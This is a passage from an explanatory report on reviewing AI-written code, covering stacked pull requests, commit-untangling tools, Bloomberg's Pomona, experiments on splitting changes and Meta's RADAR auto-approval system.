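Bodkin and colleagues also collected statements from people at AI companies. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that Anthropic had reached a stage of AI adoption in which automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. These individual accounts don't measure how much code either company reviews, but they suggest that some developers now regard reading every change as unnecessary or impossible.

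Someone may have read the code even when no review is recorded. In the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the person who invoked the agent was often the only human participant. GitHub records comments and approvals on a pull request, but not whether that person checked the code in her editor before opening the pull request. In projects that let trusted developers merge before review, the later review may also be missing from the original pull request. However, even a thorough reading by the person who instructed the agent does not replace a colleague's review, because she may not notice a mistake in her own instructions.

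Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that work would stop until they could. The proposal is for companies developing the most advanced AI, and it covers everyone responsible for the work, not only its reviewers. A software team could use a simpler version to check whether reviewers understood the changes they approved without comment. It could pick some of those approvals at random and ask the reviewer the next day what the change does and how it could fail.

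## How AI-written changes are split into smaller ones

At the company that He and colleagues studied, most changes were small, but the large ones contained most of the code. To split a large change, a coding agent can divide the work before it writes any code and submit the parts as *stacked changes*, where each small change builds on the one before. Alternatively, the agent can write all the code first, and a tool can then *untangle* it, sorting the edits into smaller changes that each serve one purpose.

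Suppose an agent adds discount codes to an online shop in 1,200 lines, 350 of which are tests. It moves the price calculation into its own file, which is a refactoring, meaning a reorganisation that doesn't change the program's behaviour. It also adds a database table for the codes, rules for applying them and an entry box on the checkout page. If the agent submits all this together, the result is a *tangled change*, which mixes edits that serve different purposes.

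### Planning a stack

An agent that plans ahead could deliver the same feature as four changes, each with its own tests.

| Position in the stack | Change | Lines | Of which tests | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (top) | Add the entry box to the checkout page | 280 | 80 | Change 3 |
| 3 | Apply a discount code to an order | 400 | 150 | Changes 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Add the table of discount codes | 140 | 40 | Nothing |
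| 1 (bottom) | Move the price calculation | 380 | 80 | Nothing |

Developers at some large companies have stacked changes for years with internal tools. GitHub began a private trial of its own version, stacked pull requests, on 13 April 2026 (InfoQ, 2026) and opened it to all repositories from 30 July. The full release followed on 6 October, according to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests generally available* (2026).

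The agent writes change 1 on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't change the shared code. It starts the second branch from the end of the first, and builds each later branch on the one before it. GitHub's *gh-stack*, a command-line tool, then opens one pull request per branch and compares each with the branch below it, so the reviewer of change 3 sees its 400 lines and not the 520 in the changes below. GitHub also provides instructions that coding agents can install to learn the tool's commands.

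The changes merge from the bottom up. According to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026), merging change 3 also merges everything below it in a single operation. Change 4 stays open, and GitHub automatically redirects it to the main branch. A team can start using the refactored price calculation while still discussing the checkout page.

GitHub's *Stacked pull requests* requires every change in a stack to meet the rules of the branch that the whole stack will merge into, usually the main branch. Otherwise an author could avoid a required approval by pointing one change at an unprotected branch.

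A stack puts changes in a single sequence even when they don't depend on each other. Change 2 doesn't need change 1, but has to wait for it because it sits higher in the stack. If the refactoring in change 1 proves controversial, the author must reorder the stack or submit the database table in change 2 separately.

A poor split can also make review harder. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub introduce le stacked pull request* warns that it can fragment the discussion, hide important dependencies and force reviewers to jump between layers. In the example, the reviewer of change 2 has to judge a database table without seeing the code that will use it. She may not notice until change 3 that the table lacks a column for an expiry date.

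### When a reviewer asks for a correction at the bottom

Suppose all four changes are open and the reviewer of change 1 wants the function `get_total` renamed to the clearer `order_total`. The agent renames it on the bottom branch, but the other three branches still build on the old version. Git, the version-control system that GitHub uses, has to *rebase* them, reapplying each branch's edits on top of the updated branch below it.

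- Change 2 doesn't use the function, so its edits reapply without trouble.
- Change 3 calls `get_total`. If it also altered lines that the correction touched, Git reports a conflict and someone has to decide how to combine the two versions. If it only calls the function from another file, Git reports nothing, but the code now refers to a name that no longer exists. The tests for change 3 should reveal this, and the agent then has to repair it.
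- Change 4 builds on change 3, so it needs rebasing again after the repair.

GitHub's tool automates the rebasing and records how the author resolved a conflict, so the author doesn't have to resolve the same one twice. But when the private trial began, InfoQ listed conflicts among the technical problems that GitHub had yet to solve and that Graphite, an older stacking tool, had spent years working on.

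Corrections could also add to the reviewers' work if every rebase cancelled the approvals of the changes above the corrected one. In the October release, GitHub keeps approvals for unchanged code, so the reviewer of change 2 presumably doesn't have to approve it again.

This saves time, but unchanged lines can behave differently when the code below them changes. Suppose the correction made the function return the price with tax instead of without. Change 3 would contain the same lines as before, but its 10% discount would now apply to the tax as well. A reviewer who had approved change 3 before the correction would have approved different behavior. After each correction, someone needs to check which of the changes above rely on the corrected code, because the differences on the screen don't show this.

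GitHub reports that repositories using stacks merged 9% more code than comparable ones after the public preview began. Over two thirds of the top 1% of repositories use stacks, and those now merge 5% faster. Teams chose whether to use stacks, so some of the difference may arise because busy or well-organised teams were more likely to adopt them. None of these figures measures defects, and more merged code also gives reviewers more to read.

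### Untangling a finished change

If the agent has already submitted the 1,200 lines in one piece, a tool can try to recover the four parts. Untangling methods usually divide a change into commits, which the author can then submit as separate changes. The methods differ in detail and some leave out the later steps, but a complete procedure looks like this:

1. **Cut the change into edit blocks.** A block is often a run of neighbouring altered lines. The discount feature might have 60 of them. A new file may start as one block and need cutting further if it serves several purposes.
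2. **Link blocks by code dependency.** The block that saves a discount code depends on the block that creates the table. Other links arise when one altered line uses a value set by another, or runs only if an altered condition is true.
3. **Link blocks by purpose.** An error message about expired codes and a paragraph in the help pages have no dependency on each other, but both belong to the discount feature.
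4. **Group the blocks**, using both kinds of link.
5. **Order the groups**, so that the table comes before the code that reads it.
6. **Check every intermediate version.** The tool applies the groups to the original code one at a time. After each one, it builds the program and runs the tests that should pass at that stage. If something fails, it reorders, regroups or merges groups and tries again.

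Code dependencies alone are not enough to group the edits correctly. Hou, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined 734 commits from two C# projects in *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning*. In 71% of the commits from one project and 62% from the other, they found edits that belonged together but had no code dependency between them.

A method that groups edits only by their dependencies can put unrelated fixes together. *ATOMIZER* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real commit. Two edits involve the same variable, but one corrects the variable's type and the other corrects a mistyped function name.

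### What the language-model methods do

Hou and colleagues' method builds a graph of the program's statements before and after the change. One language model receives the dependencies between altered statements, including those that run through unaltered code, and proposes how to split the change. A second model receives the altered statements with their immediate surroundings and proposes a split based on shared purposes. A third combines the two proposals, and the first two then accept the result or object, for up to three rounds. The first two models initially disagreed in 49% of cases, but most discussions ended after one round.

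Atomizer, the method of Zhu and colleagues, first groups changed statements that depend on one another into clusters and adds the few unchanged lines needed to understand them. For each cluster, a language model then infers what changed, how this affects the program and why the developer probably wanted it. The model assigns the cluster to a category such as bug fix, feature, refactoring or test, and writes a one-line summary. Clusters with the same category and similar summaries go into one group. Finally, a review step looks for the main purpose of each group and removes clusters that don't fit it.

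Jiang, Kim and colleagues' *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) focuses on the last two steps of the procedure. An agent reads the change and the project, then proposes an ordered set of groups. Their system, RucTangle, tries out the intermediate versions and uses any error messages to improve the plan.

| Method | Input | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | The edits and a graph of dependencies between statements | 1,612 C# and over 14,000 Java commits, made by merging single-purpose ones | 72% (C#) and 69% (Java) of altered statements in the right group |
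| Zhu and colleagues | Clusters of dependent edits with essential context | The same C# and Java collections, plus a small set of real commits that experts had sorted | 57% on the merged C# commits; 62% (C#) and 65% (Java) on the real ones |
| Jiang and colleagues | The finished change and the project's original code | 131 changes to Python projects by an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | Every intermediate version ran; no measure of correct grouping |

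The percentages for Hou and Zhu count only altered statements. Both papers also give figures above 90% that include unaltered statements, which a method gets right by leaving them alone. If a commit has 95 unaltered and 5 altered statements, and the method puts 3 of the 5 in the right group, it scores 60% on altered statements and 98% on all statements.

The 15-point gap between Hou and colleagues' method and Atomizer doesn't show that their method is 15 points better, because the two teams probably tested or scored differently. In Hou and colleagues' tests, one language model with a plain prompt reached 60% on the C# commits, more than the full Atomizer system reached in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Zhu and colleagues write that they tested on the most recent 10% of commits, but their breakdown by size adds up to all 1,612 commits.

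Studies disagree about whether a commit's size affects how accurately it is split. Hou and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lower in projects whose commits had more altered statements. Zhu and colleagues found that Atomizer's accuracy fell only from 60% on the simplest C# commits to 58% on the most complex, but they measured complexity by a graph that includes unaltered code, so it doesn't reflect only the size of the change.

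If each line counts as one statement, an accuracy of 72% would leave about 340 of the 1,200 lines in the wrong group, and the reviewer wouldn't know which ones. She could easily overlook a discount rule among 300 lines of refactoring, because she expects nothing there to change the program's behaviour.

Some of these errors, however, are matters of opinion. Researchers build the test data by merging commits that developers had made separately, and treat the original commits as the right answer. Hou and colleagues inspected 50 errors and found that their method had split too finely in 34 and too coarsely in 16. In 17 of the 34, the developer's original commit had mixed unrelated edits, so the method was arguably right to split it.

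There is also no agreed answer on whether to keep tests with the code they test. Four experienced developers rated the explanations that Hou and colleagues' method gave for its groups, and mostly found them clear and useful. But in one case the method had separated a bug fix from its tests, as the original commits did, and one developer thought they belonged together. Atomizer would tend to separate the discount feature from its tests too, because it compares a cluster only with groups in the same category. The feature's reviewer would then have to open another change to see what the agent had tested.

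### Why intermediate versions break

Even when changes are grouped sensibly, the program may not run after every commit. Jiang and colleagues tested four other ways of splitting the agent's changes, including a version of Atomizer that they adapted to Python. Depending on the method, the program ran after every commit in 63% to 79% of the resulting histories. Splitting by file gave 73%, and making each edit block a separate commit gave the lowest figure, 63%.

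One cause is that some edits have to be made together. In the discount example, the agent moved `get_total` to a new file and updated the lines that import it. If the move is committed first, the imports still point to the old file and the program fails to start. If the imports are updated first, they point to a file that doesn't contain the function yet. The program fails either way, so the two edits have to share a commit.

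Another cause is that nobody has run the intermediate versions. The agent tested the finished feature, and perhaps some earlier drafts, but not a version of the shop with the new price file but no discount codes. A stack avoids much of this problem because the agent can test each layer before starting the next.

A single line can also serve two purposes. Suppose the agent moved a line that adds up the order and, in the same edit, made it subtract the discount. In a stack, the agent would move the line unaltered in change 1 and add the discount in change 3, so the reviewer would see two simple edits. The finished change contains only the final version of the line, and RucTangle can't recreate the missing step because it assigns every edit to exactly one commit and preserves the final code. If the line goes with the refactoring, that commit depends on discount rules that don't exist yet. The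 tool then has to place the refactoring after the rules or combine them, and either way the reviewer can't see the refactoring separately from the discount.

When a version fails to run, RucTangle first tries a different order. If that doesn't help, the agent gets up to two more sessions to regroup the edits. If those also fail, the system merges neighbouring commits until the version runs. Merging always works if the finished program runs, because in the worst case it puts everything back into one commit. The perfect score for running is therefore meaningful only alongside the amount of splitting. The changes typically added 350 lines and removed 26. The median number of commits per change was eight, and only one of the 131 changes remained whole.

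"Running" here means only that pytest, a common testing tool for Python, can find and load the project's tests, not that the tests pass. RucTangle also did well on the stricter measure of whether tests pass. On average, 1.7% of the tests that passed at the end had broken at some point along the way, compared with 16% to 32% for the other methods.

Intermediate versions that run are also useful after the merge. If a bug appears, a developer can test the version in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the cause and repeat, which takes about three tests for eight commits. Jiang and colleagues gave coding agents the split history and the result of such a search, then asked them to repair faulty changes. The success rate rose from 27% to 31% for one model and from 31% to 36% for another. In a smaller test of four more models, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse.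 Agents made all the repairs, so these results don't show whether a person reviewing the commits would find more defects.

### Pomona at Bloomberg

Bloomberg's engineers have tried giving an agent only small jobs in the first place. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for minor improvements to existing code and submits them one at a time. The tool keeps a list of tasks ranked by usefulness and ease of review. It takes the top task and aims for a change of about 10 lines. If the task needs more, the tool is instructed to do part of the work and put the rest back on the list.

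One team used Pomona from mid-March to mid-June 2026. A team member started each run by hand, aiming for one change a day, and Pomona produced 39 changes in 55 working days. Of these, 26 fixed violations of style and correctness rules that an automatic checker had found. Most of the others added tests or removed unused code.

The changes were larger than intended. They ranged from 5 to 168 lines, with a median of 37 and a mean of 58. Pomona most often exceeded its target on repetitive edits, such as applying one rule throughout a directory. Nine changes had more than 100 lines, and the team merged over half of those within the same working day. The team later raised the limit to 100 lines and added an automatic check that rejects anything longer. Instructing the agent to keep changes small evidently wasn't enough, and the check doesn't depend on the agent following that instruction.

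The team merged 32 of the 39 changes, or 82%. Four of the seven rejected changes were duplicates, created when someone reran Pomona before anyone had reviewed its previous change. The team rejected two more for undesirable formatting and closed the last without giving a reason. Excluding duplicates, the team merged 32 of 35.

Half of the 39 changes were closed within 2 hours and 14 minutes, and 25 of the merged changes were approved without comment. Williams and colleagues take both as signs that the changes were easy to review, but they didn't measure reading time or look for missed defects.

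The small number of changes Pomona produced probably mattered as much as their small size. The 39 changes contained about 2,250 lines. At 200 lines of code an hour, a reviewer would need 12 minutes per working day to read them. The team deliberately limited the tool to this pace, and most of the 12 engineers surveyed elsewhere in Bloomberg would have accepted only two or three such changes a week.

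Pomona also never had to split anything like the discount feature. It put useful but hard-to-review jobs in a category marked "Worth doing, plan the split" and didn't get to them during the trial. Williams and colleagues list getting agents to split large tasks reliably as a subject for future research.

### Limits on size and number

Pomona's 100-line rule is unusual. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviewed 50 documents on how software projects and companies are responding to coding agents. Restricting contributions was the response projects had adopted most often, but the restrictions described in the paper concern who may submit changes, how many and on what terms, not how long a change may be.

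- Rust, a programming language, accepts AI-written changes only if the contributor discloses the use of AI and has arranged the work beforehand. The changes must also be noncritical, well tested and well reviewed.
- LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, bans agents that act in its public spaces without human approval.
- Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes changes from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for.
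- Ladybird, a web browser, accepts code only from its own maintainers.
- GitHub lets any project limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once.

These rules may reflect what worries maintainers most. All nine of the maintainers' documents in the review discussed what projects should expect of contributors, and seven discussed who is responsible for a change. A line limit doesn't resolve either issue, because a contributor can submit 50 lines without having read them.

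A limit on the number of open changes can discourage splitting. An outside contributor who divides the discount feature into four pull requests uses four of the allowed places instead of one. Stacks seem unlikely to help, because GitHub requires all the branches of a stack to be in the same repository, and outside contributors normally work in their own copy. They can still open each part after the previous one merges, but a slow reviewer could then delay the feature for weeks.

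## Whether splitting helps reviewers find more defects

Splitting a change makes each review shorter but leaves the same amount of code to read. The few experiments that have tested whether splitting helps reviewers all used human-written code. In the most direct test, reviewers of a split change found no more defects than reviewers of the whole change.

### One pull request or two

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 people to review about 100 lines of edits to a small arcade game written in Java. Twelve were professional developers, and the rest were master's and doctoral students. They first added three features to the game to get to know its code. The edits they then reviewed were a new behaviour for one enemy and a refactoring that moved a method from the individual enemy classes into their parent class. These edits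 touched seven files and contained three functional defects that the researchers had planted.

Half of the participants received everything in one tangled pull request, while the rest received two pull requests, one for the new behaviour and one for the refactoring. The researchers assigned people at random after balancing the groups for experience and knowledge of the game. They set no time limit and measured the reviews from screen recordings.

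| Measure | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Mean review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

Each group had 14 reviewers looking for three defects, so it could have made at most 42 finds. The group with the tangled version made 48% of these, and the group with the split version made 40%. A difference of this size could easily be chance. The timing data include only 18 of the tangled group's 20 finds, perhaps because the researchers counted comments, so the real gap may be even smaller.

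The experiment had too few people to rule out either a useful benefit or a harmful effect from splitting. The published means and standard deviations give a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect, from a loss of 26 percentage points of yield to a gain of 12. In the Personal Software Process, slow readers found about 10 percentage points more of their defects than fast readers. Splitting could help by that much, and an experiment of this size would probably not detect it.

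The drop in false alarms is the only statistically significant result in the table, but it is fragile. Six people in one group and one in the other each raised a single false alarm. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The researchers also tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one would appear significant by chance.

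The recordings suggest how splitting might reduce false alarms. People with two pull requests opened more of the related files before judging the code. In the tangled group, three of the six false alarms came from people who worked out the purpose of the edits and went straight to checking them. One reviewer objected that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too.

Di Biase and colleagues found no significant difference in reviewers' understanding or the number of improvements they suggested, but other researchers sometimes report the findings too favourably. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, credits splitting with improving both, as well as reducing false alarms. Di Biase and colleagues recommend splitting because they saw some benefits and no significant harm, but their sample was too small to rule out harm.

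The experiment is also weak evidence about large changes. The tangled version had only half as many lines as the lower of Smart Bear's limits, so its size may not have caused any problems that splitting could fix. Splitting mainly gave each pull request a single purpose. Di Biase and colleagues acknowledge that the result might differ for larger changes, or for people who have to review many changes in a day.

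Both groups took about 14 minutes, so they read at roughly 420 and 450 LOC an hour. Their yields were similar, as expected if yield depends mainly on the time a reviewer spends on each line. But the yields could also look similar because the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

### Better answers about split changes

An earlier experiment gives more encouraging results, although it measured understanding rather than defects found. In *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, Tao and Kim (2015) asked 18 computer science students questions about 12 real changes, each of which mixed several purposes. Each student saw the edits file by file, the usual way, in one session, and saw a different set of changes with the edits grouped by purpose in the other. Because every student worked both ways, a few unusually good students could not distort the comparison as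 they might in di Biase's experiment.

The students scored an average of 9.40 when the edits were sorted by purpose and 7.94 when they were not, an improvement of 18% (p = 0.01). They also took longer, at 40.6 minutes compared with 35.9, though this difference was not significant. Much of the improvement could have come from the extra time, since the students earned 13.9 points per hour with sorted edits and 13.3 without, a gain of only about 5%. Tao and Kim suspect that the students needed the extra time to get used to an unfamiliar display, in which case practised reviewers might gain more.

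Most of the questions were about what a change did, where or why. One was about whether there was anything wrong with a 21-line change to Ant, a tool for building programs. A developer had renamed a method's parameter but left the old name in the line that used it, so the method ignored the value it received. The project's tests didn't catch the mistake, and the developer corrected it soon afterwards. Tao and Kim's tool put the faulty lines in their own group, separate from the edits that the change's description covered. That could easily help a reviewer notice them, but the published results are total scores, so they don't show whether it did.

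The changes were even smaller than di Biase's, averaging 38 lines. Tao and Kim also chose them from the 54 changes, out of 78, that their tool had split exactly as human judges did, so the students never encountered the errors that untangling tools make.

Developers generally like the idea of splitting changes. *Helping developers help themselves*, by Barnett, Bird and colleagues, describes ClusterChanges, a Microsoft tool that groups edits by linking the definition of something, such as a function, to the places that use it. According to a summary of the paper with the same title (2015), the tool found more than one substantial group in nearly 42% of 1,000 changes to Microsoft Office. That share may be too high, because the tool could break up repeated edits with one purpose, such as adding the same log message in many places.

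Sixteen of 20 developers agreed with the way ClusterChanges had divided their own changes, and some asked to use it. They already knew how the parts of the code fitted together, so their approval shows that the groups made sense, but not that a reviewer would find more defects in them.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared whole and split versions of AI-written changes. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) had people review nine pull requests but varied the explanations they got from an AI reviewer. The researchers deliberately chose pull requests of manageable size, which excludes the ones a team would most want to split. A study planned by Treude and Baltes won't test splitting either. They plan to count the defects that developers find in agents' changes when shown the edits alone, or the edits with the original prompt,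 a short explanation or the full record of the agent's session.

An experiment could test this by giving reviewers the same 1,000-line change, either whole or in five parts, with a total reading time of either one hour or five. If reviewers with the split version found more defects in the same total time, splitting itself would help. If reviewers with five hours found more defects but splitting made no difference, the benefit would come from time alone.

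### The same reading in smaller packages

A reviewer's *reading load* is the total number of lines she has to review in a period. Splitting reduces change size but does not affect reading load.

Suppose a 2,000-line change contains 40 defects, and a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour finds half of them. At that speed she needs ten hours, whether she receives the code as one change or as ten changes of 200 lines. If she has only two hours, she has to read 1,000 lines an hour in both cases, which leaves 12 minutes for each of the ten small changes.

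The table gives two estimates of how many defects she finds. The first uses Paulk's equation, and the second assumes that she finds defects at a constant hourly rate.

| What the reviewer does | Total time | Defects found (Paulk) | Defects found (constant rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one 2,000-line change | 10 hours | 20 | 20 |
| Reads ten 200-line changes | 10 hours | 20 | 20 |
| Reads one 2,000-line change | 2 hours | 14 to 17 | 4 |
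| Reads ten 200-line changes | 2 hours | 14 to 17 | 4 |
| Reads two of the ten changes carefully and approves eight unread | 2 hours | 4 | 4 |

Paulk's equation is probably too optimistic at 1,000 LOC an hour, but splitting alone makes no difference under either assumption.

As the last row shows, splitting could do harm by making rushed reviews harder to detect. A two-hour review of 2,000 lines is easy to spot in the records as rushed, but ten approvals of 200-line changes look like good practice even if the reviewer opened only two of them. A team that measures only change size would record an improvement. At He and colleagues' company, silent approvals multiplied even though most changes were small.

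Splitting can help reviewers find more defects only if something else changes too. The reviewer might spend more time in total, colleagues might share the reading, each line might become quicker to understand, or the reviewer might reject a bad design before reading the rest.

### More time or more reviewers

People may be more willing to start a short review. GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* describes an agent's 1,721-line change that adds product search to a shopping assistant. In this invented but familiar story, the reviewer sees the line count and puts the review off. She might find an hour that afternoon for a 400-line part. Separate parts also give reviewers natural places to stop, which they need because ten hours of reading takes at least five sittings under Fagan's two-hour limit.

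However, neither experiment showed a clear effect on time. Reviewers of the split version took 6% less time in di Biase's experiment and 13% more in Tao and Kim's, and either difference could be due to chance. The participants had small tasks and no deadline, so the results are weak evidence about a busy reviewer with a long queue.

Public review records might help show whether splitting improves defect detection, since developers have stacked changes for years in Gerrit, a review tool that several large open-source projects use. Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems*, studied 29,580 chains of dependent changes from 15 projects. They write that chained changes in OpenStack, a collection of cloud-computing software, received more comments on specific lines than separate changes of similar size, but their table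 gives lower medians for the chained changes. Among changes of 30 to 99 lines, for example, the median is 4 comments for chained changes and 15 for separate ones. The study therefore doesn't establish that reviewers look more closely at chained changes.

Sharing the work among colleagues is more promising, because each person has less to read. GitHub's example divides the product search into four parts: the catalogue data, the search service, the chat's connection to that service, and the display. GitHub suggests that someone responsible for data review the first part and someone responsible for the interface review the last. If five people with two hours each take 400 of the 2,000 lines, they can all read at 200 LOC an hour and together find 20 of the 40 defects. Specialists may find more in code they know well.

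This works only if the colleagues have time to spare. If all five also submit 2,000 lines that week, the team has ten hours to read 10,000 lines, and everyone is back to 1,000 LOC an hour. At He and colleagues' company, the number of changes grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers. Splitting can move work from busy reviewers to idle ones, but it can't make up for a shortage of review time across the whole team.

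In Porter and colleagues' experiment at Lucent, additional reviewers brought no clear gain, but all the reviewers read the same code. The result doesn't count against sharing a stack, where each person reads different code and has more time for each line.

### Quicker understanding and early rejection

A change with a single purpose should be easier to follow because the reviewer doesn't have to work out which edits belong together and has less to remember. Tao and Kim's scores fit this explanation, but di Biase and colleagues found no difference in how well people understood the code.

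Splitting a change could make up for a severe shortage of time only if it made the code much quicker to understand. A reviewer with two hours would have to understand each line five times as quickly to do as well as one with ten. If the 6% time saving in di Biase's experiment were real and also applied to large changes, it would cut ten hours of reading by 36 minutes.

The gain could be much larger for changes that mix routine edits with difficult ones. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 lines move existing code without altering it. If the author submits the move separately, the reviewer may be able to confirm in half an hour that nothing else changed, and then read the remaining 800 lines in four hours. If the two are mixed, she has to look for alterations throughout the moved code. Tao and Kim give a small example from JFreeChart, a charting library. In a 64-line change, a developer added a missing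 pair of parentheses whose absence had reversed the result of a condition. The change's description didn't mention the correction, but their tool put that line in a group of its own.

Early rejection also saves reading time. Suppose reviewers reject one in five features for a design flaw they can see in the first 200 lines. Reviewing five whole features of 2,000 lines each takes 50 hours at 200 LOC an hour. If the reviewers stop after one hour on the bad one, the total falls to 41 hours. The yield on the other four goes up only if the reviewers spend the nine saved hours reading them more slowly.

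Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with agents' changes. Belhouchette and colleagues found that when the bottom change in a chain needed a lot of review, the changes above it tended to as well, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.61. Problems spreading upwards from the bottom change could explain this, but so could a difficult feature that attracts more discussion at every level.

A reviewer can also reject a large change early by reading its description and main files first. If the agent writes the whole stack before submitting any of it, as in GitHub's example, early rejection saves the reviewer's time but not the agent's. Submitting the bottom part alone and waiting for a decision before writing the rest would avoid wasted work, but the agent would have to stay idle or switch to another task.

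### Defects between the parts

Reviewers can find some defects only by comparing two parts of a split change. GitHub recommends that the reviewer of the search service ask whether that part handles errors and empty results or leaves them to a later part, and that the reviewer of the display check that it covers loading, empty and error states. GitHub also lists as an advantage that the person responsible for the interface doesn't have to check the underlying data.

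Suppose the search service returns an empty list both when no product matches and when the catalogue fails to load. The reviewer of the search service accepts this because she assumes the display code will tell the two cases apart. The reviewer of the display code sees that it shows a clear message for an empty list, and accepts that too. When the catalogue fails to load, customers see a message saying the shop doesn't sell what they want. Each reviewer checked their own part properly and had no reason to look at the other's code.

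Dividing the parts among several reviewers makes mismatches between parts harder to catch. Ten parts form 45 pairs. If one person reviews all ten parts, she reads both parts of every pair. If five people review two parts each, only five of the 45 pairs have a reviewer who has read both parts. Most pairs may be unrelated, in which case this count overstates the problem. Still, dividing the work this way gives reviewers the most time for each line but makes them least likely to notice a mismatch.

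No study appears to have counted how many defects come from interactions between the parts of a split change. A team therefore can't work out whether the additional defects reviewers find by reading more slowly outnumber those they miss because different people review different parts. The answer probably depends on where the author divides the code. Two unrelated bug fixes are unlikely to conflict, but a service and the only screen that uses it depend on each other throughout.

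A reviewer can also lose sight of the overall design. In *Code review is theater now*, Bristowe argues that if a 40,000-line change were split into 4,000 changes of ten lines each, a reviewer could read every one and still miss that the whole approach is wrong, because she took no part in the reasoning behind it. Bristowe works for Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, and he wants automated checks to take over much of what teams expect from review. His example is extreme, but the objection also applies to changes split into fewer parts. Each new table, function or setting can look reasonable even when the feature duplicates something the program already has.

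### Switching and waiting

Reviewers have to reorient themselves at each new part of a split change. In di Biase's experiment, reviewers who found a second defect took an average of 388 seconds to find it after the first when the change was split, compared with 263 seconds when it was tangled. The researchers attribute the extra time to switching between pull requests. Only six people in each group found a second defect, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

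If each switch does take two minutes, the nine switches between ten parts take 18 minutes. That is 3% of a careful ten-hour review but 15% of a hurried two-hour one. For Bristowe's 4,000 changes, switching would take about 130 hours on top of 200 hours of reading. Switching time is therefore a reason not to split too finely, but hardly an objection to dividing 2,000 lines into ten parts. Each switch would take longer if the reviewer returned days later and had forgotten the previous part.

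Dependent changes also have to wait for one another. Belhouchette and colleagues found that changes in chains took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as separate changes of similar size. The gap varied a lot, as their figures for changes of 30 to 99 lines show.

| Group of projects | Median review time, chained | Median review time, separate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStack | 324 hours | 180 hours |
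| Wikimedia | 20 hours | 11 hours |
| ONAP | 25 hours | 25 hours |

For Wikimedia changes of under ten lines, chained changes finished sooner than separate ones. The study also compares part of a chain with an unrelated change of the same size, rather than with the same work submitted as one change. Four chained 100-line changes could each take longer than a separate 100-line change and still merge sooner than a single 400-line change. The comparison shows that dependent changes often wait, but not that splitting delays the complete feature.

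In all three groups of projects, changes in the middle of a chain had longer median review times than those at either end. Developers also rearranged the dependencies of about a third of all chained changes during review, which can force a reviewer to recheck what she has already read. In one ONAP case, a reviewer told the author that his change couldn't merge because the change it was built on had been abandoned.

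### Keeping the whole change in view

An overview of the design can address some of these problems. GitHub advises reviewers to "read top-down, review bottom-up", meaning they should look at the finished feature first, to see what the stack is meant to produce, and then check the parts in the order they build on each other. The author could add a page that explains what each part does, what it requires from the others and which alternatives the author or the agent rejected. In the product-search example, both reviewers could check the code against a line stating which part reports a failed catalogue.

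But the overview has to be right, and one written by an agent may describe what the change was meant to do instead of what the code does. Conley suspected that authors' notes at Cisco stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves, and a confidently worded summary could have the same effect. Treude and Baltes's planned experiment should show whether a short explanation helps developers find defects in changes written by agents or leads them to accept bad changes.

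Someone can also review the assembled change after the parts have passed. A second complete reading of the 2,000 lines at 200 LOC an hour would take another ten hours and cancel any saving. A shorter final review would cover only the places where the parts meet. If those come to 200 lines, it adds one hour, or 10%, to the reading time. The reviewer can also run the finished feature from the top branch of the stack and try awkward cases, such as switching off the catalogue. She should choose some of these cases herself rather than rely only on the agent's tests.

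A precaution that takes less work is to give closely connected parts to the same reviewer. If one person reviews both the search service and the chat's connection to it, she can compare them without extra reading, and she loses less time switching between them if she reviews them in one sitting. The team still has to find someone who knows both areas well enough.

Waiting is easier to reduce when parts don't depend on each other, because the author can submit them separately instead of stacking them. Most chains in Belhouchette and colleagues' data were short, with a median of two changes in 12 of the 15 projects. An agent can produce a stack of ten changes in minutes, but if the reviewer asks for a different design in the first, the agent may have to rewrite the other nine, and she will have to reread any she had already reviewed.

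## Reducing the number of lines people must review

Splitting a change into smaller ones does not reduce the total number of lines reviewers must read. If a team has no spare review hours, its reviewers can read more slowly only if they have fewer lines to review. The team can let software approve some changes without a human reviewer, or persuade authors to submit less code that needs checking. Meta has tried automatic approval on a large scale.

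### How RADAR sorts changes

Meta's system for approving low-risk changes is called RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Adams and colleagues describe a sequence of checks:

1. RADAR classifies the change by author and source. The author may be a person, a conventional program that applies one fixed rule, a program that uses a language model, or RACER, a Meta coding agent that works from stored prompts called runbooks.
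2. It applies the eligibility rules for that source. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents (failures in live services) in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. It also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. Human authors need a suitable role and a place on an on-call rota. Open-source code and code subject to US financial-reporting law always go to a person.
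3. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Runbooks with a good record qualify if the change is among the safest 50%, and other AI sources if it is among the safest 20%. For changes by people, the default is the safest 5%.
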